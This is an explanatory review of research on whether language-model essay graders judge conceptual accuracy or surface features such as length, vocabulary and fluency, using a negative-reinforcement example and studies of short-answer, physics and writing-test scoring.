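# Can language models judge whether a long student essay is conceptually accurate?

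## What an essay mark is supposed to measure, and how a language model produces one

The educational testing industry has for many years used computer programs to mark written work, a practice called automated essay scoring. The older programs calculate features of a text, such as its length or the rarity of its words, and learn from large sets of marked essays how to turn those features into a score. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't need to be trained on marked essays first, so a teacher can paste in an essay and ask for a mark. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, describe students asking the models to estimate how good their essays are, and academic staff beginning to try them for marking and feedback.

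In this report, a grader is a program that scores essays, and a marker is a person who does. Graders often give marks close to those markers give, but that doesn't show what the graders' marks depend on. They may depend on the essay's conceptual accuracy, meaning whether its statements about the subject are true and whether it defines, relates and applies its concepts correctly. They may also depend on its surface features, which are the measurable properties of the writing (length, vocabulary range, sentence complexity, grammar and spelling).

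### Two paragraphs on negative reinforcement

Suppose a psychology exam asks students to explain negative reinforcement and give an example, and two students answer as follows.

> Negative reinforcement is one of the most effective ways to discourage undesirable conduct. When an unpleasant consequence reliably follows an action, the individual gradually becomes less inclined to repeat it. A motorist who receives a substantial fine for speeding, for instance, will probably drive more cautiously afterward.

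> Negative reinforcement it is when a bad thing stop because you did something, so you do that thing more. Like in the car it keep beeping untill you put the seatbelt on and then it stop, so next time you put it on. It is not same as punishment, punishment make you do the thing less.

The clumsy answer is correct. Negative reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely by removing something unwanted after a person behaves as desired, while punishment makes a behaviour less likely by adding an undesired consequence. The IRIS Center's *Reinforcement*, a teaching resource from Vanderbilt University, distinguishes them this way. The seatbelt alarm is a stock example of negative reinforcement, and also appears in UCF Pressbooks' *Operant conditioning*. The fluent answer describes punishment throughout but calls it negative reinforcement. Real students often make this mistake. eCampusOntario's *Conflation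 of Negative Reinforcement and Punishment*, a note for teachers, attributes it partly to everyday speech, in which people say "negative reinforcement" when they mean punishment.

A marker who wants to know whether students understand the concept might give the clumsy answer 8 out of 10 and the fluent one 1 or 2, because the fluent one says only that consequences change behaviour. In a test of written English, the fluent answer would score higher than the clumsy one and could earn a 9. The marks change because the two markers are assessing different constructs, a construct being the ability or knowledge that a mark is meant to measure.

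Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a mark as a measure of its construct. A mark can therefore be called valid or invalid only once we have said what it is meant to measure. A 9 for the fluent paragraph is accurate as a mark for English but not for psychology. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning of scores, not of the test itself. He named two ways for a score to go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as a psychology mark would if it took no account of whether the definition was right. It can also be affected by something outside the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. His example is a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading demands, on which poor readers and people with limited English get scores that are too low. The student who wrote the clumsy paragraph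 could also get too low a mark if the person or program marking it reacts to the spelling.

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) tests whether features unrelated to the construct, the quality a score is meant to measure, affect the scores of a language-model system. The system scores short, essay-like answers about how to act in a described situation. Meaningless padding, spelling errors and the sophistication of the writing had little effect. The designers had built the system with the construct in mind, so the result shows what careful design can achieve on short answers and does not carry over to a general chatbot marking a long essay.

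University essays are seldom meant to test knowledge alone. The three British universities that supplied essays to Corsi and colleagues all publish marking criteria that cover command of sources, argument and critical analysis, but also style, structure and presentation. Messick noticed the same problem in mathematics, where skill in communicating ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. A psychology marker may therefore properly deduct marks for the clumsy paragraph's grammar. But it is hard to see how the fluent paragraph could deserve the higher mark under any psychology department's criteria.

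Reliability is a separate property, which is how little a mark changes when the marker, the grader or the occasion changes. A grader that gives the fluent paragraph 9 and the clumsy one 3 on all five runs is perfectly reliable, but it misjudges the psychology.

### From essay to mark

A language model receives a text and generates a continuation, one small piece at a time. To use it as a grader, someone has to write a prompt, which is the text that goes in along with the essay. The prompt published by Corsi and colleagues first tells the model that it is an experienced examiner at the university in question and asks it to mark the submission on the university's scale of 0 to 100. Optional blocks can then add the marking criteria, the share of earlier essays that fell into each degree class, and an instruction either to judge each criterion separately before settling on a mark or to choose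 a degree class first and then a mark within it. The prompt ends with the required format of the answer. The models in that study returned a mark, a probability for each mark the university permits, and a figure for their own confidence, which turned out to be uninformative.

The model graded each essay separately, without access to the others. Apart from what the prompt contained, it therefore lacked the sense of what this year's students can do that a human marker has after reading forty scripts.

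A language model can mark an essay without checking each of its statements against a textbook. It computes probabilities for what text should come next, and the mark is part of that text. Many current models generate some reasoning first, and a designer can add a search tool or a separate fact check, but a plain request for a mark guarantees none of these. What the model learned about reinforcement during training can affect the mark, and so can the polish of the sentences, but the mark doesn't show how much each contributed.

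Most graders can also give reasons for their marks, but these help less than one might expect because they are generated text too. Nagl (2026) discusses this problem in *SoK*, a review of methods for marking law exams. If the grader must quote the passage that earns each point, a simple program can confirm that the passage is in the essay. Nagl leaves the examiner to judge whether the passage means what the grader takes it to mean and whether it deserves the points. For example, a grader could quote the fluent paragraph's sentence about unpleasant consequences, word for word, as proof that the student understands negative reinforcement.

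The mark depends a good deal on what the prompt includes besides the essay. If it includes only the task, the model has to take its marking standard from its training. Nagl reports that models in this case agree with experts only on questions they can answer correctly themselves.

A rubric, a written list of criteria with the points or levels each can earn, supplies some of the missing standard, though how much depends on the rubric. The condensed Cambridge rubric in the study by Corsi and colleagues describes first-class work as showing "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis". That description applies to any essay on any subject, so the grader still has to work out what command of this material would look like. A rubric for this one question might instead offer two points for stating that something unpleasant stops, three for stating that the behaviour becomes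 more frequent, and two for the difference from punishment. The fluent paragraph would earn no points under that rubric.

A reference solution, a sample answer written by the examiner, is even more concrete, but it covers only one route to the answer. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models on German law exams, giving them the task alone, with a rubric, with a reference solution, and with both.

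None of those four prompts contained graded examples, meaning other students' essays with the marks they received. Such examples can show a model how severely a department marks. Corsi and colleagues deliberately left them out, partly because earlier research had found that reordering a fixed set of examples could move a model from near its best performance to near chance, and partly because any success would have reflected the choice of examples as much as the model. Examples are also no substitute for subject matter. Al Zubaer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to mark German criminal-law papers in which the models had graded examples but no rubric or sample solution, and their agreement with the markers was close to zero. The models were older, which may partly explain the failure.

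Small changes in wording can matter as much as these larger choices. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) covers 570 students' papers from a 35-point computer vision exam. When the researchers added a short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 freely downloadable models differed from the human marks by an average of 8 points or more, and three of them stopped marking. Most of those models had been usable without the preamble. The harm came from two sentences about withholding credit, one of which told the model never to give partial credit.

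### Why a long essay is harder than a short answer

Everything needed for a correct answer to the question about negative reinforcement would fit on an index card. Undergraduate essays are much longer. Those in the study by Corsi and colleagues averaged between about 1,300 and 1,700 words, and the researchers set aside 172 short-form items as a separate genre. The criminal-law papers that Al Zubaer and colleagues used averaged more than 6,500 words.

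A long essay may make dozens of claims, and the grader has to decide how much each one matters. If three out of forty are false, they could all be minor errors about dates, or one could be the definition that the rest of the essay depends on. Students also make correct claims that the answer key doesn't list. For example, the key might mention the seatbelt alarm, while a student writes about riders who squeeze a horse's sides and release the pressure when it turns. Both are textbook cases of negative reinforcement, but the grader has to understand the concept to give credit for the second, because the key has nothing to match it against.

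Good essays on the same question can differ in their whole line of argument. Al Zubaer and colleagues point out that law students can reach the same conclusion through several coherent chains of reasoning, and that the marker has to check each chain for correctness and for consistency across the student's entire paper. Nagl defines an open-text answer as one for which no answer key could list every acceptable text.

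Some errors follow from earlier errors. A student might define negative reinforcement as punishment on the first page, then on the fourth design a classroom programme that applies the wrong definition without a flaw. The programme gets the psychology wrong, but its reasoning is sound. German examination law does not allow an examiner to penalise such a consequence as if it were a new mistake. Nagl shows how awkward the arithmetic can become even when the student has made no mistake. If the first question is worth four points and the second six, a student might give a defensible answer to the first that means the second never arises. The student then loses six points for omitting an unneeded step if the total is out of ten, but gets full marks for less than half the work if it is out of four. Someone has to decide how to score such cases, and the grader can apply that decision only if it is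 in the prompt.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Researchers usually judge a grader by comparing its marks with those of human markers. For example, suppose a human marker gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and two graders mark the same essays.

| | Marks for the four essays | Correlation | QWK | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | | |
| Grader X | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
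| Grader Y | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Correlation measures how closely paired marks fall along a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation. Any perfect rising line gives a correlation of 1, so grader X gets a 1 even though every mark is wrong. Nagl gives the example of grades that are all three points too high, which preserves the ranking of the students but not the decisions about who passes. Rank correlation compares only the order of the essays.

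Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, squares each disagreement and compares the total with what chance would produce. If a marker gives 6, a grader's 5 costs one unit and a grader's 1 costs twenty-five. In formula,

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed squared disagreement}}{\text{squared disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Grader Y is out by one mark on two essays, for a total of 2. Pairing the same marks at random would give 6 on average, so its QWK is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) gives the conventional labels, which class anything from 0.60 up to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. Both graders here fall in that range, including the one that got every mark wrong. The same paper warns that QWK depends on how the scores are distributed. When nearly all the essays deserve similar marks, chance alone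 produces little disagreement, so the same small errors lower QWK much more.

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the two marks, regardless of which is higher, in the same units as the marks. On the computer vision exam in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, marked out of 35, the best grader differed from the human marks by 1.64 points on average, while two markers differed from each other by 2.61.

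The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between the essays, rather than from differences between markers or marking occasions. If the essays contribute a variance of 30 and the markers and occasions contribute 10, the correlation is 30/40, or 0.75. It suits panels of markers and repeated runs of one grader. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) distinguishes a version for absolute agreement from a version for consistency. If one marker is five marks harsher than the rest on every essay, the absolute-agreement version falls but the consistency version does not.

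In the table, grader X does better than grader Y on correlation and QWK but worse on mean absolute error, so a study that reports only one of these figures can favour either grader. Grader Y also compresses its marks towards the middle, marking weak work too high and strong work too low. Corsi and colleagues found this compression in every model they tested.

### Why knowledge and good writing arrive together

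Fluent prose and sound knowledge are related in students' essays, so a grader's agreement with markers who attend to knowledge is weaker evidence that the grader attends to it too. A student who has done the reading has more to say and writes more. Someone who understands a concept finds it easier to write clearly about it, and technical terms such as "aversive stimulus" count as both subject knowledge and rare vocabulary. Consistent with this, Corsi and colleagues found that length and richness of vocabulary predicted the markers' marks as well as the graders'. The markers were not necessarily rewarding length or vocabulary for its own sake, since the longer essays may have contained more psychology.

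If 90 essays in a class of 100 are either well written and correct or badly written and confused, a grader that responded only to style would put all 90 on the same side of the pass mark as a marker who cared only about the psychology. The two would disagree about the other ten, which resemble the two paragraphs on negative reinforcement, but two competent markers ordinarily disagree roughly as much. Corsi and colleagues note that surface features vary with students' language background and schooling, so the correct but clumsy essays will come disproportionately from people writing in a second language.

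## Short answers: checking knowledge against a known answer

Knowledge and good writing usually occur together in essays, so it helps to look first at tasks that require little writing. Science teachers often ask students to explain one idea in a few sentences, and the examiner can list beforehand what a correct explanation contains. A grader that can't tell right from wrong in these short answers is unlikely to do so in an essay.

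### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A multiple-choice test gives full credit to a student who reaches the right option by faulty reasoning. To examine students' reasoning, *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (Savage and Rebello, 2025) removed the options from three questions in a standard test of energy and momentum. Students in a large American physics course then wrote out their answers with evidence and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1,153 responses (the paper elsewhere reports 1,131 students). It gave one point for the correct answer and one for reasoning that used physics principles properly, and a response counted as fully correct only if it earned both. One marker also scored a random sample of 231 responses.

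GPT-4o judged 33%, 27% and 45% of the responses to the three questions fully correct, compared with 34%, 30% and 45% for the marker. Totals can be this close even when the two disagree about individual students, because a lenient verdict on one offsets a harsh verdict on another. Cohen's kappa compares the verdicts student by student. Like QWK, it corrects for chance, but it treats every disagreement alike. Kappa was 0.74, 0.65 and 0.89 for the three questions. At these rates, a kappa of 0.65 means that GPT-4o and the marker disagreed on roughly one response in seven. That is still good agreement, especially since the published prompt contains no sample answer and GPT-4o had to rely on the physics it learned in training.

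In one question, a bullet bounces off a steel block and sticks in a wooden one, and students compare the speeds of the blocks. The steel block moves faster, because both collisions conserve momentum and a bullet that rebounds transfers more of it. One student chose the steel block but wrote that the collision with the wooden one doesn't conserve momentum. GPT-4o marked the answer correct and the reasoning incorrect. On the multiple-choice version, this student would probably have received full credit.

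Savage and Rebello give three examples of this kind but don't report how many GPT-4o missed, and one of the three is doubtful. A student correctly wrote that finding the height two spheres reach after a collision requires both the momentum and energy principles. GPT-4o rejected the reasoning for lack of detail, as a strict marker might, but classified the response as "Omission of Energy Conservation". It put 37% of all responses to that question in the same category, so its breakdown of students' misconceptions is less trustworthy than its totals.

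*The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) measures how often models miss a misconception behind a right answer. Students answered multiple-choice mathematics questions online and explained their answers in 16 words on average. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule gives the wrong answer to (−5) − (−8). Among 3,702 test responses, 61 combined a right answer with a misconception. Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 70.5% of these, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model that anyone can download, detected 83.6%.

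Gemma also wrongly flagged misconceptions for 18% of the 2,221 students whose reasoning was sound, or about eight false alarms for every real misconception it found. When the researchers removed the mark scheme from the prompt, Gemma caught just as many misconceptions, but its false alarm rate rose to 25.4%. The mark scheme therefore mainly helped students who had reasoned correctly.

Another, looser check on a grader is whether students who chose the right answer score higher than those who didn't. In *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (Allen, Shanker and Rebello, 2025), physics students answered a multiple-choice quiz question and then defended their solution in at least 50 words, without numbers or formulas. GPT-4o scored these arguments out of 5, using a rubric and an example of an ideal answer. On a hard quiz, students who chose the right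 option averaged 2.14 and those who chose a wrong one averaged 1.12. On an easier quiz, the averages were 2.77 and 2.53.

The differences are in the direction we would expect if GPT-4o were responding to the physics. But students who solve a hard problem probably also write fuller arguments, and no marker scored the same work for comparison. The small gap on the easier quiz is especially hard to interpret, because students who picked a wrong option may have written mostly sound arguments, or GPT-4o may have missed their errors.

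### Matching keywords

A grader could mark many short answers correctly without following the reasoning. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Mixtral, an open model that newer models have long since surpassed. They asked it to write the rubrics it would use for 12 middle-school science questions, most of them about heat and the motion of particles. When the prompt included a few students' responses with their marks, the rubrics got worse. One rule required only that the student's model "shows the water molecules before and after heating", which a student can satisfy without knowing what heating does to molecules.

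Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, described the result as "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025). For example, a student mentions that the temperature rises, and the grader credits the student with knowing that the particles speed up, though the student never wrote that. A grader could easily make the same mistake with the fluent paragraph on negative reinforcement, which has the term, an unpleasant consequence and a change in behaviour.

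Mixtral graded much more accurately when it had a list of specific rules. Without one, it put about a third of the responses at the right level, which is no better than guessing when most questions have three equally common levels. It got 50% right with the human experts' rules and 55% with rules it had written itself after seeing the experts' description of each level and their rules for the other 11 questions.

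The rubrics written after seeing marked responses matched the experts' rules badly, and many of the bad rules listed keywords with no reasoning behind them. Yet Mixtral scored 48% of responses correctly with these rubrics, almost as many as with the experts' own rules. Wu and colleagues suggest that students who use the right words have probably also understood the idea. If so, accuracy on ordinary students' work would differ little between keyword rules and rules about reasoning.

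Newer models seem to do more than match words. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) tested GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen on 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of students' science answers with official labels. The models scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five points, including whether it related the concepts correctly and whether it contradicted the reference solution. Contradictory answers are the important test because they can use the right vocabulary to make a false statement. Contradictory answers averaged 1.27, lower than irrelevant answers (1.57), partly correct answers (2.48) and correct answers (3.08).

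Zhao and Li also measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer would outscore a randomly chosen incorrect one. The figure was 91% for GPT's scores, 59% for word count, and 74% for word overlap with the reference solution. With a pass mark of 3, GPT still passed 77 incorrect answers and failed 77 of the 250 correct ones. All three models were wrong on the same 89 answers, so polling several models would not have caught those errors.

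In other tests, graders were too generous to text that was merely on topic. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) reports how automatic evaluators scored answers that fitted the reading passage but not the question. The scores fell but were still much too high, when they should have been close to zero. Shuffling the words of an answer had the same effect. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer scoring, recommends evaluating questions that depend on meaning separately, because a single QWK for a whole test hides the most serious failures.

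### With an answer key, without one, and with a false one

A specific answer key usually makes graders more accurate and less lenient. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which ChatGPT scored 60 short answers by medical students. It scored them 0.37 to 0.47 points higher than the markers did on a 5-point scale when it had no rubric for the particular question, but the difference disappeared when it had one.

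In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how far graders rely on the answer key. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from English school exams and university textbooks. The older GPT-3.5 had written the answers, so the graders may have done better than they would on real students' work. Each model marked the answers three times: without a solution, with the correct one, and with one that the researchers had corrupted, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying a number by ten. The table gives the results for the average of the five models' marks.

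| Solution in the prompt | Average error, as a share of the available marks | Rank correlation with the markers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.89 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.77 |

For comparison, the individual markers were off by 0.051 on average from the mark that most of them gave.

Without the correct solution to compare against, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the markers had given zero. These were one-mark calculations with plausible numbers in the right units. In one, GPT-3.5 worked out the force on the bottom of a swimming pool but left out air pressure, so its figure was nearly seven times too small. Giving the models the correct solution reduced such cases from 13 to 2, but it also raised the number of correct answers that all five marked zero from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues attribute these errors to the models rejecting answers that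 differed from the expected one only in rounding or phrasing.

The false solution led all the models to mark correct answers as wrong. This was partly because the prompt told them to mark strictly by comparing the answer with the solution, though it also allowed credit for other correct methods. The models evidently had much of the relevant physics knowledge, because they marked fairly well with no solution at all, but that knowledge often did not stop them from marking a correct answer wrong when the key contained an error.

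Even with a good key, how well a model grades depends on the type of answer. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini scanned pages from 296 students at ETH Zurich, each with the matching page of the rubric. The model agreed closely with the teaching assistants on written answers and reaction equations, but less well on calculations and drawings. Handwritten calculations are harder to read from an image than typed ones, which may partly explain the difference from the physics results.

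### Borderline answers and rewordings

Graders find it harder to decide how right an answer is than whether it is right. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) also used SciEntsBank, to test Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model that anyone can download. The prompt contained the question, the reference solution and the possible labels. With only "correct" and "incorrect" to choose from, the model agreed with the official label 76% of the time (kappa 0.51). With five labels, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", agreement fell to 57% (kappa 0.34). The model most often confused correct answers with partly correct ones, and it frequently labelled irrelevant answers partly correct.

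The researchers then let the grader pass uncertain cases to a human. They ran it ten times on every answer and accepted a label only if enough runs agreed. With two labels, requiring all ten runs to agree instead of a bare majority raised accuracy on the accepted answers from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share the grader marked itself fell from 98% to 86%. Even when all ten runs agreed, the label was wrong almost one time in five. With five labels, the same change raised accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1% and left a human with nearly half the answers to mark.

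Deng and colleagues also altered the students' answers with software that added typing errors or extra words, paraphrased the text, or swapped in synonyms. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy. Typing errors and extra words lowered it somewhat, and synonyms lowered it most.

The two examples in the paper's appendix suggest that the grader did not penalise students for unusual vocabulary. In one, the tool had changed "The motor will go on" to "The alarm will go off", and the grader correctly marked the new sentence wrong. In the other, the tool had turned a correct explanation of why topaz is the hardest of several minerals into gibberish. The grader rejected that too, but its reason was that the student had named quartz, which the answer never mentioned (graders also invent content in their written feedback). Two examples can't show how many of the other swaps changed the meaning.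 The paraphrases are better evidence about wording, and they suggest that this grader could recognise a correct short answer in different words.

### What a long essay lacks

Short answers are easier to grade because each one makes few claims, the examiner can list what a correct answer contains, and there is little room for style. A long essay does not fully meet any of these conditions.

Even on short answers, the grader that Deng and colleagues tested agreed less with the official labels when "partially correct" was added as an option, and that label fits nearly every undergraduate essay.

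Essays also have no complete answer key, though the reference solutions for law exams come close. Yeadon and colleagues gave the same five models 55 scripts, some written by students and some by AI, each containing five physics essays of about 300 words on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. The models' rankings barely correlated with the markers' average (−0.10 to 0.15), and guidance on the content did not help. Showing the models example essays with their marks cut the average error from about 13 marks to 3 but did not improve the ranking. The markers hardly agreed with one another either (average correlation 0.05), so we can't tell from these essays whether the models misjudged the physics. On the short questions, all three markers had given the same mark 77% of the time.

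Style can vary even in short answers. Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, studied 116 German schoolchildren's explanations of why two astronauts can hear each other only when their helmets touch. The explanations averaged 35 words, and experts had rated the physics and the language separately, ignoring spelling and punctuation. Using the experts' scoring scheme for the physics, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini gave the same score as the experts about three-quarters of the time.

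The programs were more likely to score the physics too low when an explanation had weaker vocabulary and sentence structure. This tendency appeared in both language models and in all nine older-style programs trained for comparison, though it was statistically significant in only five of the eleven. Each one-point drop on the five-level language scale multiplied the odds of too low a score by between 1.3 and 3.9. The researchers found no consistent tendency to overmark well-written explanations. This suggests that a grader is more likely to mark the clumsy but correct paragraph on negative reinforcement too low than to mark the fluent student's too high. As Feser and Tschisgale point out, the experts had to infer understanding from the same imperfect sentences, so their ratings could also be wrong. But if language can affect the score for 35 words of physics, it has far more opportunity to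 do so in a 1,500-word essay.

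## General writing tests: length, grammar and vocabulary as evidence of quality

A grader should not mark down a physics explanation for weak vocabulary, but it may be right to mark down an essay for this in a general writing test, where grammar and vocabulary are part of what is being measured. These tests ask for an opinion or a story on a broad topic, such as the case for limiting car use in cities. The student needs only common knowledge or a short article that comes with the question. It is less clear whether length should count, because examiners don't want to reward padding, yet good essays tend to be long.

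### Programs that measured writing

The first essay-marking program, Project Essay Grade, appeared in 1966. The best known is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999, including on the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Like the others, it weights measured features of an essay in a formula that predicts the mark a person would give. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that used a small set of features and could apply one formula to every question in a test, which requires little knowledge of any particular question.

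Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became a prominent critic of essay-scoring programs. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he writes that advocates first justified the programs by how closely they reproduced human marks, and that this proved insufficient. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) summarises a 2014 critique in which he examined College Board exams and tests he had given his own classes. He concluded that length was the main predictor of an essay's score and that the programs must be counting words.

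The markers' own scores support him. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, analysed 1,783 essays by American eighth-graders on whether computers are useful. Length correlated at 0.74 with one marker's scores and 0.75 with the other's, while the two markers' scores correlated at 0.72. So length predicted each marker's scores about as well as the other marker's scores did. Kundu and Barbosa doubt that the markers were rewarding length itself, because better writers produce more good sentences in the limited time students have.

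A formula fitted to such essays can't distinguish length due to ability from length due to copying and pasting. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) had writers try to fool the program. Repeating whole paragraphs or using stock phrases such as "on the other hand" could raise the score. They warned that e-rater could fail as the only scorer in a high-stakes test. Powers and colleagues noted in 2014 that later versions flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters.

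Perelman's next challenge was the BABEL generator, a program that turns three keywords into grammatical nonsense. One of its essays includes the clause "weirdo constitutes both a contentiously authentication and an irascible disenfranchisement". E-rater consistently gave BABEL essays 5 or 6 out of 6. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes the detector ETS built in response. The flag and the detector each catch a known trick, but neither makes the score depend on what an essay means.

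Newer programs used neural networks, which learn their own features from marked essays, and had similar weaknesses. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues altered 2,600 school essays and had five programs score them again in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020). They inserted song lyrics, passages from politicians' speeches, Wikipedia sentences on other subjects or repeated lines, changing up to a quarter of each essay. On average, unrelated content raised the scores.

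Programs varied widely around that average. EASE, the one built on hand-picked features, gave higher scores to about 80% of the altered essays. One of the neural networks did so for fewer than one in ten essays with added text. On one question marked out of 60, the average score for BABEL nonsense ranged from 22 to 53, depending on the program. When the researchers showed 200 people original and altered essays, between 72% and 92% of them scored the altered version lower, depending on the type of addition.

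Kabra and colleagues also inserted well-known falsehoods into the essays, and two of the five programs raised the scores of about half of them. Inserting true facts led to slightly higher scores than inserting false ones. But human participants lowered their scores by 24% for the false statements and by 29% for the true ones, explaining that the additions were irrelevant or badly placed. Neither set of statements was related to the essays, so the experiment mostly tests whether a grader notices that a sentence doesn't belong.

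Duplicating an essay is a more direct test of length, because it doubles the word count without adding content. Ravindran and Choi (2025) tried this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, using a grader built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* reports that the score rose by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. That paper's own newer system scored duplicated answers slightly lower.

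### Do language models reward length?

A language model given only a rubric and an essay uses no formula fitted to markers' scores, so it may not depend on length as the older programs do. How well such models agree with markers varies widely between studies. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviews 65 studies, in which quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97.

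Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, made the comparison more uniform by giving 22 models the same prompt and essays. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which markers had scored from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 1,000 essays each, while four of Anthropic's Claude models scored only the first 50.

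The markers' scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length. For the open-weight models, the median correlation was 0.42 and none exceeded 0.51. The median model gave scores 0.52 points higher than the markers on the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) and 0.78 points lower on the longest fifth (478 words or more). Part of this difference is probably because every model kept its scores close to the middle of the scale, while the markers gave most of their low scores to short essays and most of their high scores to long ones. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that the markers had scored 6.

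Both the models and the markers tended to rank longer essays higher, which by itself makes their scores agree to some extent. Rangel and Davalos removed this effect with a partial correlation. Let M be the model's scores, H the markers' and L the length, and write r for the correlation between any two of them. Then

$$r_{MH\cdot L} = \frac{r_{MH} - r_{ML}\,r_{HL}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ML}^2)(1 - r_{HL}^2)}}$$

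The median correlation between models and markers was 0.53. With 0.42 and 0.73 for the correlations with length, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.53 - 0.42 \times 0.73}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.42^2)(1 - 0.73^2)}} = 0.36$$

The researchers report the same median. The figure stayed above zero for all 18 models, so their scores reflect something other than length that markers value. Controlling instead for the median model's scores leaves a correlation of 0.64 between length and the markers' scores. The markers' scores therefore followed length, or something that accompanies it, much more closely than the models' scores did.

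Results differ on other collections of essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on ASAP 2.0 and on two collections of essays by English learners, DREsS and ELLIPSE. The table shows how closely scores followed length in each study.

| Essays | Study | Markers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
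| Eighth-graders on computers | Kundu and Barbosa | 0.74 and 0.75 | 0.20 (GPT-3.5), 0.66 (Llama 2) |
| ASAP 2.0 | Rangel and Davalos | 0.73 | 0.42 (median of 18) |
| ASAP 2.0 | Kucia and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.47 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| DREsS | Kucia and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.39 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| ELLIPSE | Kucia and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.33 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The models' scores followed length less closely than the markers' did on the American school essays, about equally on DREsS, and more closely on ELLIPSE. The markers' correlation with length varied more across datasets, from 0.18 to 0.75, while Llama 3.1 70B's stayed between 0.33 and 0.47. Across the seven questions in ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos found that the correlation with length ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 for the markers and from 0.33 to 0.52 for the models. The models agreed best with the markers on the questions where the markers'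 scores correlated least with length.

The same model may therefore reward length more than one group of markers does and less than another, so it is wrong to say in general that language models reward long essays.

### A grader that only counts words

Rangel and Davalos also tested a grader that uses only the word count. It learned the boundaries between scores from 100 marked essays, then scored the rest with a QWK of 0.688. The best open-weight model reached 0.604 when used directly, and averaging the three best models and setting the boundaries in the same way gave 0.621. The agreement between two markers on this collection is 0.745.

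The strongest models did better than the word counter on the 50 essays they scored, with agreement of 0.748 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.734 for Claude Opus 5.5. With so few essays, the 95% interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85, so its true agreement could be below the word counter's or well above that between two markers.

Adding length to the average of the three best open-weight models raised QWK to 0.758. In one version, the formula was

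$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39 \ln(\text{words})$$

where m is the models' average score. One essay of 610 words got a 3 from all three models. The formula gave about 3.7, which fell in the band for a final score of 4, and the markers had given it a 5. So length moved the score in the right direction.

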